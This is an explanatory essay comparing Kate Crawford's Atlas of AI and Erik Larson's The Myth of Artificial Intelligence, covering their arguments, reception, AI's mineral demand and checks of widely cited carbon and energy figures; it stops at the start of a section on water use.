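# Kate Crawford's Atlas of AI and Erik Larson's The Myth of Artificial Intelligence: their arguments, evidence and reception

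## What are the two books, and why are they discussed together?

*Atlas of AI*, by the Australian researcher Kate Crawford, and *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, by the American computer scientist Erik J. Larson, are critical studies of artificial intelligence (AI), the effort to make computers do things that would take intelligence in a person. Crawford describes AI as an industry with mines, warehouses, badly paid workers and military customers. Larson examines AI's methods for drawing conclusions and argues that they lack a kind of reasoning people use all the time. Both books came out in the spring of 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT, and reviewers were discussing them together within months.

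### The technology both authors have in mind

Most of what companies sold as AI in 2021 was machine learning, and that is still true now. In machine learning, a programmer writes a procedure that uses examples to adjust a very large set of numbers, rather than writing the rules directly as in older software. A program that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, for instance, learns from photographs that somebody has already labelled. These are its training data, the term for the text, images or other records from which a system learns patterns. The numbers start out arbitrary, so the first answers are no better than guesses. After each wrong answer, the procedure calculates which numbers contributed to the error and shifts them slightly. After millions of corrections, the program can sort photographs that were not among the examples.

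Engineers call it deep learning when the numbers are arranged in many successive layers. A Los Angeles Review of Books essay on Crawford's book and three others describes the same cycle, in which data pass through layers of artificial "neurons", the first outcome is random and therefore wrong, and a signal goes back to the beginning.

No one tells the program what a cat is. It picks up whatever regularities the examples contain, including ones nobody wanted. Sue Halpern, writing in The New York Review of Books (2021), describes a hiring program at Amazon. Its developers trained it on the résumés of people the company had hired over ten years, almost all of them men, and found that it recommended only men. Much of what Crawford and Larson argue starts from this dependence on examples. Crawford asks where the examples came from, who labelled them and whether anyone asked permission, while Larson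 doubts that any number of past examples can produce understanding.

A large language model is a machine-learning system trained on vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. The basic training needs no human labels, because the model learns to predict the next word and that word is already in the text, though people still rate and correct the answers of finished chatbots. Such models run in data centres, which the industry calls "the cloud". These are buildings full of computers that need power, cooling and a lot of land. The largest in the world as of 2018, at Langfang in China, covered 6.3 million square feet, which Halpern converts into 110 football fields.

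The best-known AI systems of 2021 were modest by present standards. GPT-3, a language model from the company OpenAI, was trained on about 570 gigabytes of text and could write short essays on request. Halpern asked it for one on the future of humanity and got sentences that sounded right but were, in her word, "vacuous". AlphaGo, from Google's laboratory DeepMind, could beat the best human players of the board game Go but could do nothing else. By December 2026 the strongest language models often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the companies that build them. They have also proved mathematical theorems that had been open for decades. Neither Crawford nor Larson had such systems to examine, which matters much more for Larson, whose subject is what the methods can do.

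### Crawford and *Atlas of AI*

Kate Crawford, born in 1974, earned her doctorate at the University of Sydney. She first studied mobile phones and social media, then big data and AI. In 2017 she and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute at New York University, which studies the social consequences of AI. She is a research professor at the University of Southern California, and in 2019 she became the first visiting chair in AI and justice at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. Her main employer is Microsoft Research, where she worked while writing Atlas of AI, her critique of the technology industry.

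*Atlas of AI* grew out of Crawford's earlier work with artists. She and Vladan Joler, who later designed the book's cover and chapter illustrations, made *Anatomy of an AI System*, a large map and essay that traces the minerals, labour and data behind a single Amazon Echo speaker. The Museum of Modern Art in New York owns a copy. She and the photographer Trevor Paglen also put on *Training Humans* (2019), a Milan exhibition of pictures that engineers had used to train AI systems. Critics pointed out that the exhibition itself displayed people's faces without their consent, which Crawford criticises the industry for doing.

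*Atlas of AI* applies the method of the Echo map to the whole AI industry, and Crawford visits some of the places she describes. The first chapter begins on a plane descending over Silicon Valley. She then drives a van east to Silver Peak, Nevada, a settlement of about 125 people on the edge of an underground lake of lithium brine. Lithium goes into rechargeable batteries, including those that give data centres backup power, so Crawford sees Silver Peak as a place where "the stuff of AI is made". Each remaining chapter covers something else that AI consumes or serves.

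| Chapter | Subject | Some of the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | Minerals and energy | The lithium ponds at Silver Peak |
| Labor | The people behind automated systems | Amazon's warehouses; Mechanical Turk, its marketplace for tiny paid online tasks |
| Data | Mass collection of images and text | Police mug shots; the emails of the bankrupt company Enron |
| Classification | The sorting of people and things into categories | ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures; Amazon's hiring program |
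| Affect | Emotion recognition, software that claims to infer feelings from faces, voices or bodies | The psychologist Paul Ekman's research on expressions; the company Affectiva |
| State | Surveillance and war | The documents Edward Snowden leaked; Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing images |
| Power | The conclusion | AlphaGo, as a product of enormous computing power |
| Space | A closing piece on private spaceflight | Technology billionaires' plans to escape a depleted Earth |

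The chapters of Atlas of AI are linked by extraction, Crawford's word for taking minerals, labour or data from places and people who get little of the value in return. Her best-known sentence is that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent". Most of the book defends the first half of that claim, that AI is not artificial, in her sense, because it consists of rock, fuel and human effort. She spends much less time arguing that AI is not intelligent, which is the subject of nearly all of Larson's book.

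### Larson and *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*

Erik J. Larson, born in 1971, received a doctorate in philosophy from the University of Texas at Austin in 2009, with a dissertation that also drew on computer science and linguistics. In the early 2000s he worked at Cycorp on applying its Cyc system to network security. Cyc was an attempt to give a computer common sense by having employees write out everyday knowledge as many thousands of logical statements, from which the program could derive further facts.

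Larson later moved to the statistical side of the field. According to his publisher, he founded two AI start-ups with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. One sorted documents by subject, and the other ranked universities by influence. He had therefore worked with both main approaches to AI, hand-written rules and patterns learned from data, before he wrote a book arguing that neither leads to a mind like ours.

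He has since started a newsletter, Colligo, and received a two-year grant from the Thiel Foundation for a second book. That book, *Augmented Human Intelligence*, written with the investor Chee-We Ng, was due from MIT Press in October 2026.

*The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* has eighteen chapters in three parts. The first, "The Simplified World", is mostly history, from the mathematician Alan Turing to present-day futurists such as Ray Kurzweil. Larson blames Turing for what he calls the intelligence error, the reduction of intelligence to problem-solving. A reviewer for The Wire Science thought Larson sounds most comfortable after the history, in the second part, "The Problem of Inference".

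That middle part takes up roughly 150 of the book's 280 or so pages, to go by the contents list of Larson's publisher, and it is the core of the argument. Its guide is the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who distinguished three ways of reasoning:

- Deduction is inference whose conclusion must be true if its premises are. If all the beans in a bag are white and this bean is from the bag, it is white.
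- Induction goes from observed cases to a general pattern or to the next case. Fifty beans from the bag have been white, so the next one probably will be.
- Abduction goes from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. There are white beans on the floor, and someone may have spilled the bag.

Cyc relied largely on deduction, while machine learning relies on induction. Larson argues that ordinary thought depends on abduction, which means inferring a plausible explanation from what we observe, and that nobody knows how to program it.

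The last part, "The Future of the Myth", covers the damage Larson thinks has come from hype, meaning claims about AI's abilities or future that go beyond the evidence. Much of it concerns neuroscience, where he believes AI mythology has distorted research. The final chapter is titled "The End of Science?".

Larson's "myth" is the belief that human-level AI, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, is inevitable because we are already on the road to it. "The path exists only in our imaginations," he writes on the first page. He does not say that human-level AI is impossible, and calls that question a scientific unknown. Later he goes further and calls deep learning, along with data-centred AI in general, "a dead end". This is a separate and much riskier claim. Someone could deny that human-level AI is inevitable and still think deep learning is quite likely to achieve it.

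### How the two came to be a pair

The two books seem to have come out on the same day, 6 April 2021. NetGalley, a service that sends early copies to reviewers, lists that date for Larson's book. De Gruyter, which hosts the electronic edition of Crawford's, gives the same date, as does an Indiana University library guide for her hardcover. Some reference works date *Atlas of AI* to 25 May 2021. Reviews of it appeared in *Science* on 16 April and in *MIT Technology Review* on 23 April, but reviewers often work from early copies, so these don't confirm the earlier date. Blackwell's in Britain lists the hardback for 4 May, and Akademika in Norway lists the book for 25 May, so the later dates are probably those of its release overseas.

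The pairing owes most to Halpern's essay "The Human Costs of AI", published in The New York Review of Books on 21 October 2021, which also covered Simon Chesterman's *We, the Robots?*, on regulation, and Kevin Roose's *Futureproof*, on living with automation. Halpern begins with a 2015 open letter, signed by Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and thousands of others, which asked for AI systems that "do what we want them to do", and she wonders what that is. Much of her answer comes from Crawford's account of lithium, data centres, scraped emails, mug shots and workers paid pennies for each small task. She discusses Larson only near the end, when she turns to the fear that machines will outwit us. She calls this "the stuff of science fiction" so far, and finds that Larson makes a convincing case that machine learning cannot reach human-level AI. She concludes that we should fear people handing over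 their own judgement to a narrow machine version of it.

Halpern's essay uses Crawford's work to establish AI's present harms and Larson's to dismiss the future danger of superintelligence (a machine far beyond human ability). Larson argues in his opening pages that the future of AI is unknown, but this doesn't justify dismissing the danger, because it leaves superintelligence possible. Only his stronger claim, that present methods do not lead to superintelligence, would support the dismissal, and only until somebody found a better method.

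Théo Corbucci reviewed only these two books in *Mythology and an atlas to better understand AI*, published by Creative Economies, and judged them complementary. He thinks Crawford makes visible what usually stays hidden, while Larson takes apart the story told about AI. Corbucci, too, considers the rule of machines science fiction, but he thinks a future in which AI benefits everyone is just as remote.

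Crawford and Larson both deny that AI is what its promoters say it is, and both dislike the way it is treated as inevitable. David Shaywitz of the *Wall Street Journal*, whom Crawford quotes on her website, summed up her target as AI "presented as disembodied, objective and inevitable".

But Crawford asks what harm AI does and who bears it, while Larson asks what its methods can do. His book is not a study of capitalism or supply chains, and he mentions the advertising money that AI earns for big technology companies only in passing. Larson wants human-level AI treated as an open scientific problem, and according to his publisher's summary, he argues that hype about existing methods holds back the development of "truly humanlike AI". Crawford wants attention on who holds power over the systems that already exist, and the kind of breakthrough Larson hopes for would not obviously help with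 that.

Crawford's and Larson's arguments don't depend on each other. A data centre uses the same amount of electricity whether or not the model inside it understands anything, and Larson's problem with inference would remain even if every data worker (a person paid to label, check, rate or write material for AI systems) earned a good wage. Since 2021, more capable systems have made Larson's claim about dead ends harder to defend, while the data centres built to run them have given Crawford more to document.

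## What does Crawford mean by calling AI an extractive industry?

In the introduction to *Atlas of AI*, Crawford offers "an expanded view of artificial intelligence as an extractive industry", comparing AI with mining and oil drilling. Hardly anyone would dispute that the AI industry uses minerals, labour and data. It is less obvious how much of the world's mining is done for AI, or whether copying a photograph from a website has anything important in common with dredging tin ore from the seabed.

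### Neither artificial nor intelligent

Crawford's description of AI as an extractive industry depends largely on her broad definition of AI. She uses "AI" to mean a "massive industrial formation" that includes politics, labour, culture and capital, and keeps "machine learning" for the technical methods. Engineers usually use "AI" to mean a program, or the methods for building one. Crawford quotes the field's standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, on the ideal agent that "takes the best possible action in a situation". She thinks definitions like this encourage people to trust machines with decisions in medicine and the courts.

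If AI means an industry, it is almost bound to be material, since every industry has buildings, fuel and staff. Crawford told MIT Technology Review (2021) that AI is "the opposite of artificial". In the ordinary sense of the word, a steel bridge is artificial even though it began as iron ore, but Crawford is objecting to the picture of AI as pure code in the cloud. She points out that an image search for "AI" brings up glowing brains and blue binary digits. In a later interview with the magazine Renewable Matter, she instead described AI in terms of three supply chains. Miners dig up the materials for the hardware, companies gather data from the public internet or buy it from brokers, and low-paid workers label the data and rate the answers.

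Crawford's claim that AI is not intelligent needs more argument. Crawford writes that AI systems cannot discern anything without either heavy training on large datasets or rules and rewards set in advance. They also need institutions to fund, test and vouch for them. She then argues that because AI at scale costs so much, its builders design it to serve "existing dominant interests", which makes AI "a registry of power".

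That last step doesn't follow from cost alone. The cost of a technology limits who can build it and therefore who chooses its goals, but expensive systems such as sewers and vaccination programmes have mostly benefited people who could never have paid for them alone. Crawford also needs evidence of what companies and governments do with AI, which her later chapters are meant to provide.

### Clever Hans

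*Atlas of AI* begins with Hans, a German horse who had become an international celebrity by 1904. His trainer, a retired mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, asked him to add, spell and name the day of the week, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. An official commission, whose members included a zoologist, a vet, a circus manager and a cavalry officer, looked for trickery and found none. Hans gave correct answers even when von Osten was away.

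But Carl Stumpf, the psychologist who led the commission, and his assistant Oskar Pfungst noticed that Hans rarely succeeded if the questioner did not know the answer or stood far away. Pfungst worked out that questioners unknowingly made slight changes in their posture, breathing and expression as the taps reached the right number, and that these changes prompted Hans to stop.

Engineers tell this story as a warning that a program can get the right answers for the wrong reasons and then fail on new data. Crawford adds that many people had a stake in the horse's intelligence, including the trainer, the newspapers, the crowds and the scientists, and argues that their money and approval helped to construct it. She also finds two myths in the story that she thinks AI has inherited. One is that an animal or a computer is so like a human mind that enough training will produce humanlike intelligence.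 The other is that intelligence exists by itself, apart from society and history.

These two criticisms are hard to reconcile. If human intelligence also depends on schools, books and other people, then dependence on data and institutions can't disqualify a machine from being intelligent. Crawford has to argue instead that human and machine intelligence differ in kind. In the Renewable Matter interview she contrasts "embodied, relational human intelligence" with systems that are "just probabilistic statistics at scale". In the book she draws on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that human expertise relies on unconscious processes, while a computer needs everything made explicit. Dreyfus was writing about programs with hand-written rules, and machine learning was partly a way to avoid having to write such rules.

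Pfungst also tested Hans with questions whose answers the questioner didn't know, and Hans failed. Language models that prove long-open theorems pass this test, since they can't be picking up the answer from the person asking. This doesn't make them intelligent in Crawford's sense, and a model can still rely on an accidental cue in its training data, as Amazon's hiring program did with men's résumés. But Clever Hans is a better argument for careful testing than for a general verdict on AI.

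### From one loudspeaker to an atlas

Crawford had studied AI for fifteen years and knew it had hidden harms. According to USC Annenberg's *Kate Crawford maps a world of extraction and exploitation*, a profile by her university, she grasped their extent only when she tried to trace a single product, the Amazon Echo voice-controlled speaker, from beginning to end.

*Anatomy of an AI System* (Crawford and Joler, 2018) starts from an Amazon advertisement in which a woman carrying a sleeping child asks the Echo to turn on the hall lights. It then maps everything involved in the Echo's reply. From left to right, the map follows the device from ore to smelter, component factory, assembly line, ship, living room and finally dump, so the device starts and ends in the ground. From top to bottom, the map runs from the woman's voice, which Amazon keeps as training data, to the mass of human knowledge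 also used in training.

Each stage on the map is a triangle adapted from Karl Marx through the media theorist Christian Fuchs. Its corners are the worker, the materials and tools, and the product. The product of one triangle becomes the raw material of the next, so a smelter's metal goes into a component and the component into an Echo, and the owner at each stage takes a profit. The customer buys the device, but she also supplies recordings of her voice and does a little unpaid work whenever she repeats a question that the Echo failed to recognize.

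The map has a scale of incomes down one side. Crawford and Joler cite Amnesty International for the income of cobalt miners in the Congo, about a dollar a day, and Bloomberg for the $275 million a day that Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, gained in early 2018. A child in the mine would need more than 700,000 years to earn what Bezos made in a day. The arithmetic is right, but it compares a wage with a rise in the value of shares. The miners' connection to the Echo is also weak, because their cobalt goes into batteries and the Echo runs on mains power unless its owner buys a separate battery base.

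Crawford and Vladan Joler acknowledge in "Anatomy of an AI System" that supply chains are hard to trace. Intel, the chip maker, has over 19,000 suppliers and needed more than four years to establish that its processors contained no tantalum from the Congo. Two outside researchers could not have audited the whole system, but they could show that its parts connect. Their mistake is to make claims about quantity as well, as when they write that turning on a light by voice takes resources "many magnitudes greater" than flicking a switch. This compares the whole planetary network with one movement of a finger. The network also handles everyone else's requests, and a fair comparison would divide the resources it uses among all of them.

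The later book is modelled on an atlas, which collects maps drawn at different scales and directs the reader's attention as much as it records the ground. Crawford acknowledges that her account is partial, and borrows from the physicist and technology critic Ursula Franklin the idea that maps "are meant to be useful" to a traveller. She thinks AI companies want a more ambitious kind of map, and quotes Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist behind ImageNet, on wanting to "map out the entire world of objects". She also doubts that transparency would be enough, because there is no single black box to open. She proposes following the links between mines, warehouses, datasets and governments. This is a good way to notice connections that nobody inside one company has a reason to look for, but it doesn't distinguish major connections from trivial ones.

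Franklin is one of several thinkers Crawford draws on. She takes the idea of the "megamachine", a system so large that most of the people in it can't see the whole, from the historian Lewis Mumford. His example was the Manhattan Project, in which 130,000 people worked in secret on the atomic bomb. Jussi Parikka's *A Geology of Media* gave her the idea of treating devices as extensions of the Earth. Crawford and Joler credit the word "extractivism" to Sandro Mezzadra and Brett Neilson, who use it for what different kinds of extraction under modern capitalism have in common.

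Readers often also connect Crawford's argument to the theory of data colonialism, which holds that companies now take data about human life much as empires took land and resources. The evidence that this theory directly influenced her is weaker. Turning Point's *Mapping the Planetary Costs of AI*, a review of the book, makes the connection through *The Data Grab* by Ulises Mejias and Nick Couldry, which was published three years after *Atlas of AI*. Neither man is among the twenty-five scholars Crawford lists as influences in her introduction. The ideas are close, though, and she does write of AI's "colonizing impulse".

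### The mines in the book

Crawford begins her minerals chapter with the gold and silver mining that built San Francisco. Because the mines were far away, people in the city could ignore the ruined rivers and stripped forests. She thinks the technology companies there now benefit from the same distance from the mines they depend on. She also makes the broader claim that mining since antiquity has been profitable only because other people bear its true costs. In support she quotes a passage from Georgius Agricola's *De re metallica* (1555) saying that mining does more harm than its metals are worth, but Agricola was summarising the critics of mining there, and he went on to answer them. Many mines have left other people to bear the damage, but this quotation doesn't show that all profitable mines have.

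The main site Crawford discusses is the lithium mine at Silver Peak. Turning Point's reviewer moves straight from Silver Peak to people driven off their land and workers risking their lives, but Crawford places the expulsions in the nineteenth-century goldfields and the Congo, and reports none at Silver Peak. She calls it the only operating lithium mine in the United States, which is still true but makes it sound bigger than it is. Albemarle (2025), which owns the mine, puts American output at less than 2 per cent of the world's lithium, almost all of it from Silver Peak.

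The site also opened before the technology boom, in 1965. The Permitting Council's *Silver Peak Lithium Mine Project Completes Federal Permitting* lists batteries, cement, tile, steel, welding and equipment for NASA and the Navy among the uses of the mine's lithium.

At the end of the chapter, Crawford stands in the ruins of Blair, a nearby gold town that lasted about twelve years, and predicts that Silver Peak "will also be a ghost town soon". She gives forty years as the most optimistic estimate. So far the mine is growing. The Federal Permitting Dashboard's *Silver Peak Lithium Mine* page records that the environmental review of an expansion finished on 27 February 2026. According to the Bureau of Land Management's *BLM approves Silver Peak lithium mine expansion*, new equipment could recover up to twice as much lithium from the same raw material. The same notice also reports that the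 agency retroactively approved facilities the mine had built without permission, which helps Crawford's case.

The sites in Asia support her argument better. Outside Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, an artificial lake holds more than 180 million tons of waste from processing rare earths, a group of seventeen metals used in magnets, screens and other components. These metals are not especially rare, but they are hard to separate. The process uses baths of strong acid, and Crawford cites a Chinese industry estimate that refining one ton leaves 75,000 litres of acidic water and a ton of radioactive residue. Following the writer Tim Maughan, she attributes China's dominance more to its willingness to tolerate the damage than to its geology. More recent figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that analyses energy supplies, fit that explanation. The IEA expects that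 by 2035 planned mines outside the leading producer could extract nearly 50,000 tonnes of rare earths a year, but the planned plants could refine less than 40,000.

On the Indonesian islands of Bangka and Belitung, unofficial miners work from makeshift rafts and dive to suck tin ore from the seabed through tubes. Middlemen mix their tin with ore from legal mines and sell it on. After that, nobody can tell which tin came from where, so it is hard to hold anyone responsible for how it was mined. Crawford traces the tin through the state company PT Timah and solder makers to Sony, LG and Foxconn, which supply Apple, Tesla and Amazon. The Congo's minerals become hard to trace in a similar way. Since 2010, American law has required companies to report whether their tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold finance armed groups there, but critics faulted Intel and Apple for auditing the smelters and never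 the mines.

The chain ends in electronic waste. Crawford cites an average smartphone life of 4.7 years and writes that discarded devices end up in dumps in places like Ghana and Pakistan. She doesn't estimate how much of this waste comes from AI.

Some of Crawford's numbers need checking. In the chapter's historical example, makers of the first transatlantic telegraph cable insulated it with gutta-percha, the latex of a Southeast Asian tree. Crawford writes that a tree yielded about eleven ounces, that the cable took 250 tons, and that a single ton required 900,000 trees. But 900,000 trees at eleven ounces each would give about 300 tons. She has probably applied the figure for the whole cable to a single ton, which overstates the number of trees felled more than 300 times. The tree did nearly die out, so the mistake doesn't undermine her point.

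### How much of the mining is for AI?

To attribute a share of a mine's output to AI, we need to know how much of the mineral goes into data centres and how much of what those data centres do is AI. *Atlas of AI* contains neither figure, and in 2021 there was little data for Crawford to use.

The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres' demand for gallium, a metal used in chips and power electronics, could reach up to 10 per cent of today's supply by 2030. *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*, from the investment research firm The Oregon Group, repeats the IEA's figures for other minerals but gives a slightly higher one for gallium.

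| Mineral | Data centres' demand in 2030, as a share of all demand in 2024 | Other large uses |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 2% | Electricity networks |
| Rare earths | 3% | Magnets for electric cars and wind turbines |
| Gallium | 11% | Other electronics and renewable energy equipment |
| Lithium | No figure in The Oregon Group's list | Batteries for cars and electricity storage |

These percentages cover all data centres, including those that store email and stream films. For copper, 2 per cent is 512,000 tonnes. If half of the construction were for AI, AI's share would be 1 per cent. Because total demand for copper is rising, data centres' share of copper in 2030 will be a little lower than the figure in the table.

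Lithium matters most for the book, but by a rough calculation, backup power for data centres would take only a small share of the world's batteries. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projects that data centres will use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts. If every data centre in the world kept ten minutes of backup power in lithium batteries, to cover the gap before its generators start, the batteries would have to hold 18 gigawatt-hours. World battery demand passed 1,500 gigawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026). Buying all of that backup in a single year would therefore take about 1.2 per cent of 2025 demand, and in practice the purchases would be spread over several years.

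The ten minutes is an assumption, and the result rises in proportion to it. An hour of storage would take about 7 per cent of the batteries, and four hours nearly 29 per cent. Backup power alone does not make AI a serious consumer of lithium, but AI will become one if AI companies start running their sites from large batteries.

Crawford's own figures support this. She says a phone contains three-tenths of an ounce of lithium and a Tesla Model S contains 138 pounds, as much as about 7,400 phones. Three years earlier, she and Joler had put the figure for a Tesla at seven kilograms, about a ninth as much. The higher figure may be the weight of a lithium compound rather than the metal, which would account for most of the gap. Even on the lower figure, a car needs as much lithium as nearly 900 phones. The lithium in the green ponds Crawford sees at Silver Peak is mainly raw material for a battery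 boom that electric cars have driven.

Gallium is a much better example of an AI mineral, because data centres take a larger share of it than of any other mineral, but the chapter doesn't visit a gallium works. Even so, data centres' demand for gallium probably causes little extra mining. Refiners recover it mainly as a by-product of aluminium and zinc, as the IEA explains, so the supply responds only weakly to demand. A company that orders more gallium chips may push up the price of gallium without causing anyone to dig another mine.

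The published shares may be too low. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the capacity of specialised AI data centres more than tripled in eighteen months, and the mineral forecasts were made before much of that growth. A new power line to a data centre also contains copper, which statisticians may well count under electricity networks. Still, energy technologies add far more to mineral demand than data centres do. The IEA estimates that electric cars, batteries, grids, wind and solar power together accounted for around three quarters of the growth in demand for the main energy minerals in 2025.

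Whether AI's small share of mineral demand undermines the minerals chapter depends on which of two claims we take Crawford to be making. She writes that without these minerals "contemporary computation simply does not work", which is true however small AI's share is. Latitude Media's *The risks of the AI energy supply chain overlap* counts at least twenty minerals in a single graphics processor, the type of chip that trains most AI systems. But she also writes of "the mines that drive AI", and says that AI demands "an enormous amount" from the Earth. To hold AI responsible for a mine's damage, she has to know how much of the mine's output goes to AI, and for most of the mines in her book that share is small. Electricity is different because operators can meter it and AI uses a far larger share of it.

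Crawford could reply that she defines the AI industry broadly enough to include phones and loudspeakers. That would raise AI's share considerably, but only because "AI" would then mean almost the same as "electronics". A stronger reply would be that the companies are the reason we lack better numbers. Intel needed four years to trace one metal, so a critic can hardly be expected to publish percentages.

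### Does one word cover ore, data and labour?

Extraction works very differently for ore, data and labour. Mining lithium at Silver Peak depletes the deposit there. If a company copies a photograph from the web, the owner still has it, but she may have lost privacy, control or a fee. A data worker sells her time for a wage, so the complaint is that the wage is too low or the conditions are bad. Marx called this exploitation, a term Crawford also uses.

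The remedies differ just as much. Pollution limits and royalties suit a mine, consent and licensing suit the use of a photograph, and a badly paid worker needs a higher wage or a union. The term "extractive" alone is not enough to choose among them.

Crawford partly acknowledges the difficulty when she writes that the mining behind AI is "both literal and metaphorical". She also claims that data mining "propels" traditional mining. This causal claim is plausible, because companies that collect more data can train bigger models, which need more chips and therefore more metal. But measuring the size of that effect raises the problem of attribution again.

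"Extractive" is also an awkward word for what is special about AI, because makers of cars, clothes and washing machines use minerals, energy and poorly paid labour too. Crawford and Joler say the key difference between AI and other consumer technology is its use of human images, texts and videos, but the comparison with mining is weakest for this data.

Other writers have stretched the word "extraction" further. Pasquinelli, in an essay on the "Nooscope", a map of AI as an instrument of knowledge, describes a corporate regime of "knowledge extractivism". If companies can extract knowledge, it is hard to think of anything they can't extract, and a word that applies to everything doesn't help us distinguish cases. The sociologist David Beer, in *AI as extraction*, admires how strongly the idea connects AI to the material world, but wonders whether anyone can bring so many different materials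 together in a single analysis.

The best defence of the term "extraction" is that it describes a bargain in which people in one place bear the harm and people elsewhere keep the value, rather than the material taken. On that reading, it doesn't matter that ore runs out and photographs don't. We can ask whether a tin miner, a person who rates chatbot answers and a woman whose face is in a dataset had a real choice, what they got, and who made money from it. A specialist in mining or in privacy law would have little reason to compare all three. Crawford also makes a testable prediction, that AI takes most from "those least able to resist". It fits the tin divers of Bangka better than it fits the staff of Enron, whose emails became training data.

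By this standard Silver Peak, her most famous site, is one of her weaker examples. The chapter describes its ponds and pipes at length, but Crawford quotes nobody who lives there and doesn't say what residents earn from the mine or lose by it. On Bangka we know who dives for the tin and who buys it, and that the islands have lost forests, fish and coral reefs.

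## How much electricity, carbon and water does AI use?

Electricity and water should be easier to attribute to AI than tin or lithium, because data centres have meters. But most operators don't publish the readings, and the figures that circulate with *Atlas of AI* are old estimates by outsiders. Three are often repeated: that training one language system emits as much carbon as five cars, that computing will cause 14 per cent of the world's emissions by 2040, and that a single data centre uses 1.7 million gallons of water a day. None of them means quite what people now think it means. The five-car figure was also much too high at the time, though AI has grown so much since 2021 that it would be much too low for a leading model today.

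### Five cars

In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated the carbon dioxide emitted by training several natural language processing (NLP) programs, which handle human language. They ran each program for up to a day, measured the power it drew, and multiplied by the training time its developers had reported. They added 58 per cent for cooling and other overheads, then converted the electricity into carbon dioxide using the average emissions rate for American electricity. They estimated that training a translation program called Transformer (big) once emitted 192 pounds of carbon dioxide, about a tenth of one passenger's share of a return flight between New York and San Francisco.

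The famous emissions figure, 626,155 pounds, is for a neural architecture search, in which software tries many designs for a network and keeps the best. Google reported that its search took 979 million training steps. Strubell and colleagues assumed that each step took as long as a step in training the full-sized Transformer, which gave 274,120 hours, or 31 years, on eight graphics processors. They put the lifetime emissions of an average car, including its fuel, at 126,000 pounds. The search's estimated emissions were about the same as those of five cars, or of more than 3,000 ordinary training runs.

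Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues could check this estimate in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) because most of them worked at Google. The developers had searched on a small stand-in task and scaled up only the best designs. Overlooking this made the estimate 18.7 times too high even for an organisation with average equipment, and Google's chips and data centres were better than average. The search used 7.5 megawatt-hours of electricity, not 656, and emitted 3.2 tonnes, not 284. The emissions were therefore 88 times lower than estimated, and equal to about an eighteenth of a car's lifetime emissions. Developers also don't repeat the search for each new model. Google reused the winning design in a chatbot called Meena, which Patterson and colleagues calculated saved 48.5 tonnes.

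The lower figure, from Patterson and colleagues, is much more reliable because Google could look up the size of the task, while Strubell's team had to infer it from a published paper. Google does have an obvious interest in a low number, and the figure leaves out the emissions from making the chips.

The recalculation appeared in the same month as *Atlas of AI*, too late for Crawford to use. But she also misreports the 2019 paper, giving a figure of over 660,000 pounds for running "only a single NLP model". The paper's figure is lower and is for the search. Somebody probably rounded 284 tonnes up to 300 and converted the result back into pounds. Halpern, in The New York Review of Books, likewise applies the five-car comparison to building and training one system, and Fortune (2023) still did so in December 2023.

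By then the claim was true of other models. Patterson and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours and emitted 552 tonnes, nearly the lifetime emissions of ten cars. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1, a language model released in 2024, gives 8,930 tonnes for the largest version, equivalent to 156 cars. Crawford expected training to consume more and more, and for the biggest models she was right. Google's researchers were more hopeful, but *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) makes its forecast conditional on the whole field adopting the most efficient methods.

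### Fourteen per cent by 2040

This figure comes from Belkhir and Elmeligi's 2018 paper, *Assessing ICT global emissions footprint*. They counted phones, computers and networks as well as data centres, and found that "if unchecked", emissions from information and communication technology (ICT) could grow from between 1 and 1.6 per cent of the world's total in 2007 to, by 2040, more than 14 per cent of the world's 2016 total.

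The claim has become stronger as writers repeated it. Crawford says the tech sector "will contribute" 14 per cent of global emissions by 2040, although she presents this as one of several estimates. Halpern restores the qualifiers "if unchecked" and "could". Afary (2026), in *AI as the Logic of Capitalist Domination*, a review for the socialist journal New Politics, says Big Tech will produce at least 14 per cent. This turns a warning about what might happen without action into a forecast, and attributes the emissions of a whole sector, including everybody's phones, to a few large companies. All three writers also omit the 2016 baseline, so 14 per cent of the 2016 total reads as a share of the 2040 total.

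The projection that the ICT sector will produce 14 per cent of world emissions by 2040 looks unlikely given the trend so far. Ericsson's *ICT sector carbon footprint 2020* puts the sector's emissions at 764 million tonnes, or 1.4 per cent of the world total, up 5 per cent from 2015. Ericsson sells network equipment, so it has an interest in a low estimate. Freitag, Berners-Lee and colleagues (2021) reviewed the published studies and think the share could be between 2.1 and 3.9 per cent if full supply chains are counted. To reach 14 per cent by 2040, emissions would have to grow by about 12 per cent a year from Ericsson's figure, or nearly 7 per cent a year from the top of Freitag's range, compared with the growth of about 1 per cent a year that Ericsson found.

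AI has since pushed up the ICT sector's electricity use, from about 940 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) in 2020 to nearly 1,100 in 2024, according to Ericsson's *Decrease in ICT's carbon footprint slows down*. That is an increase of only 4 per cent a year, and the sector's emissions fell slightly in the latest year because its electricity got cleaner.

Crawford also cites a Swedish prediction that data centres' electricity demand would rise about fifteenfold by 2030. Data centres used roughly 200 terawatt-hours a year in the 2010s, so this would mean about 3,000, three times the latest official projection.

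### 1.7 million gallons a day

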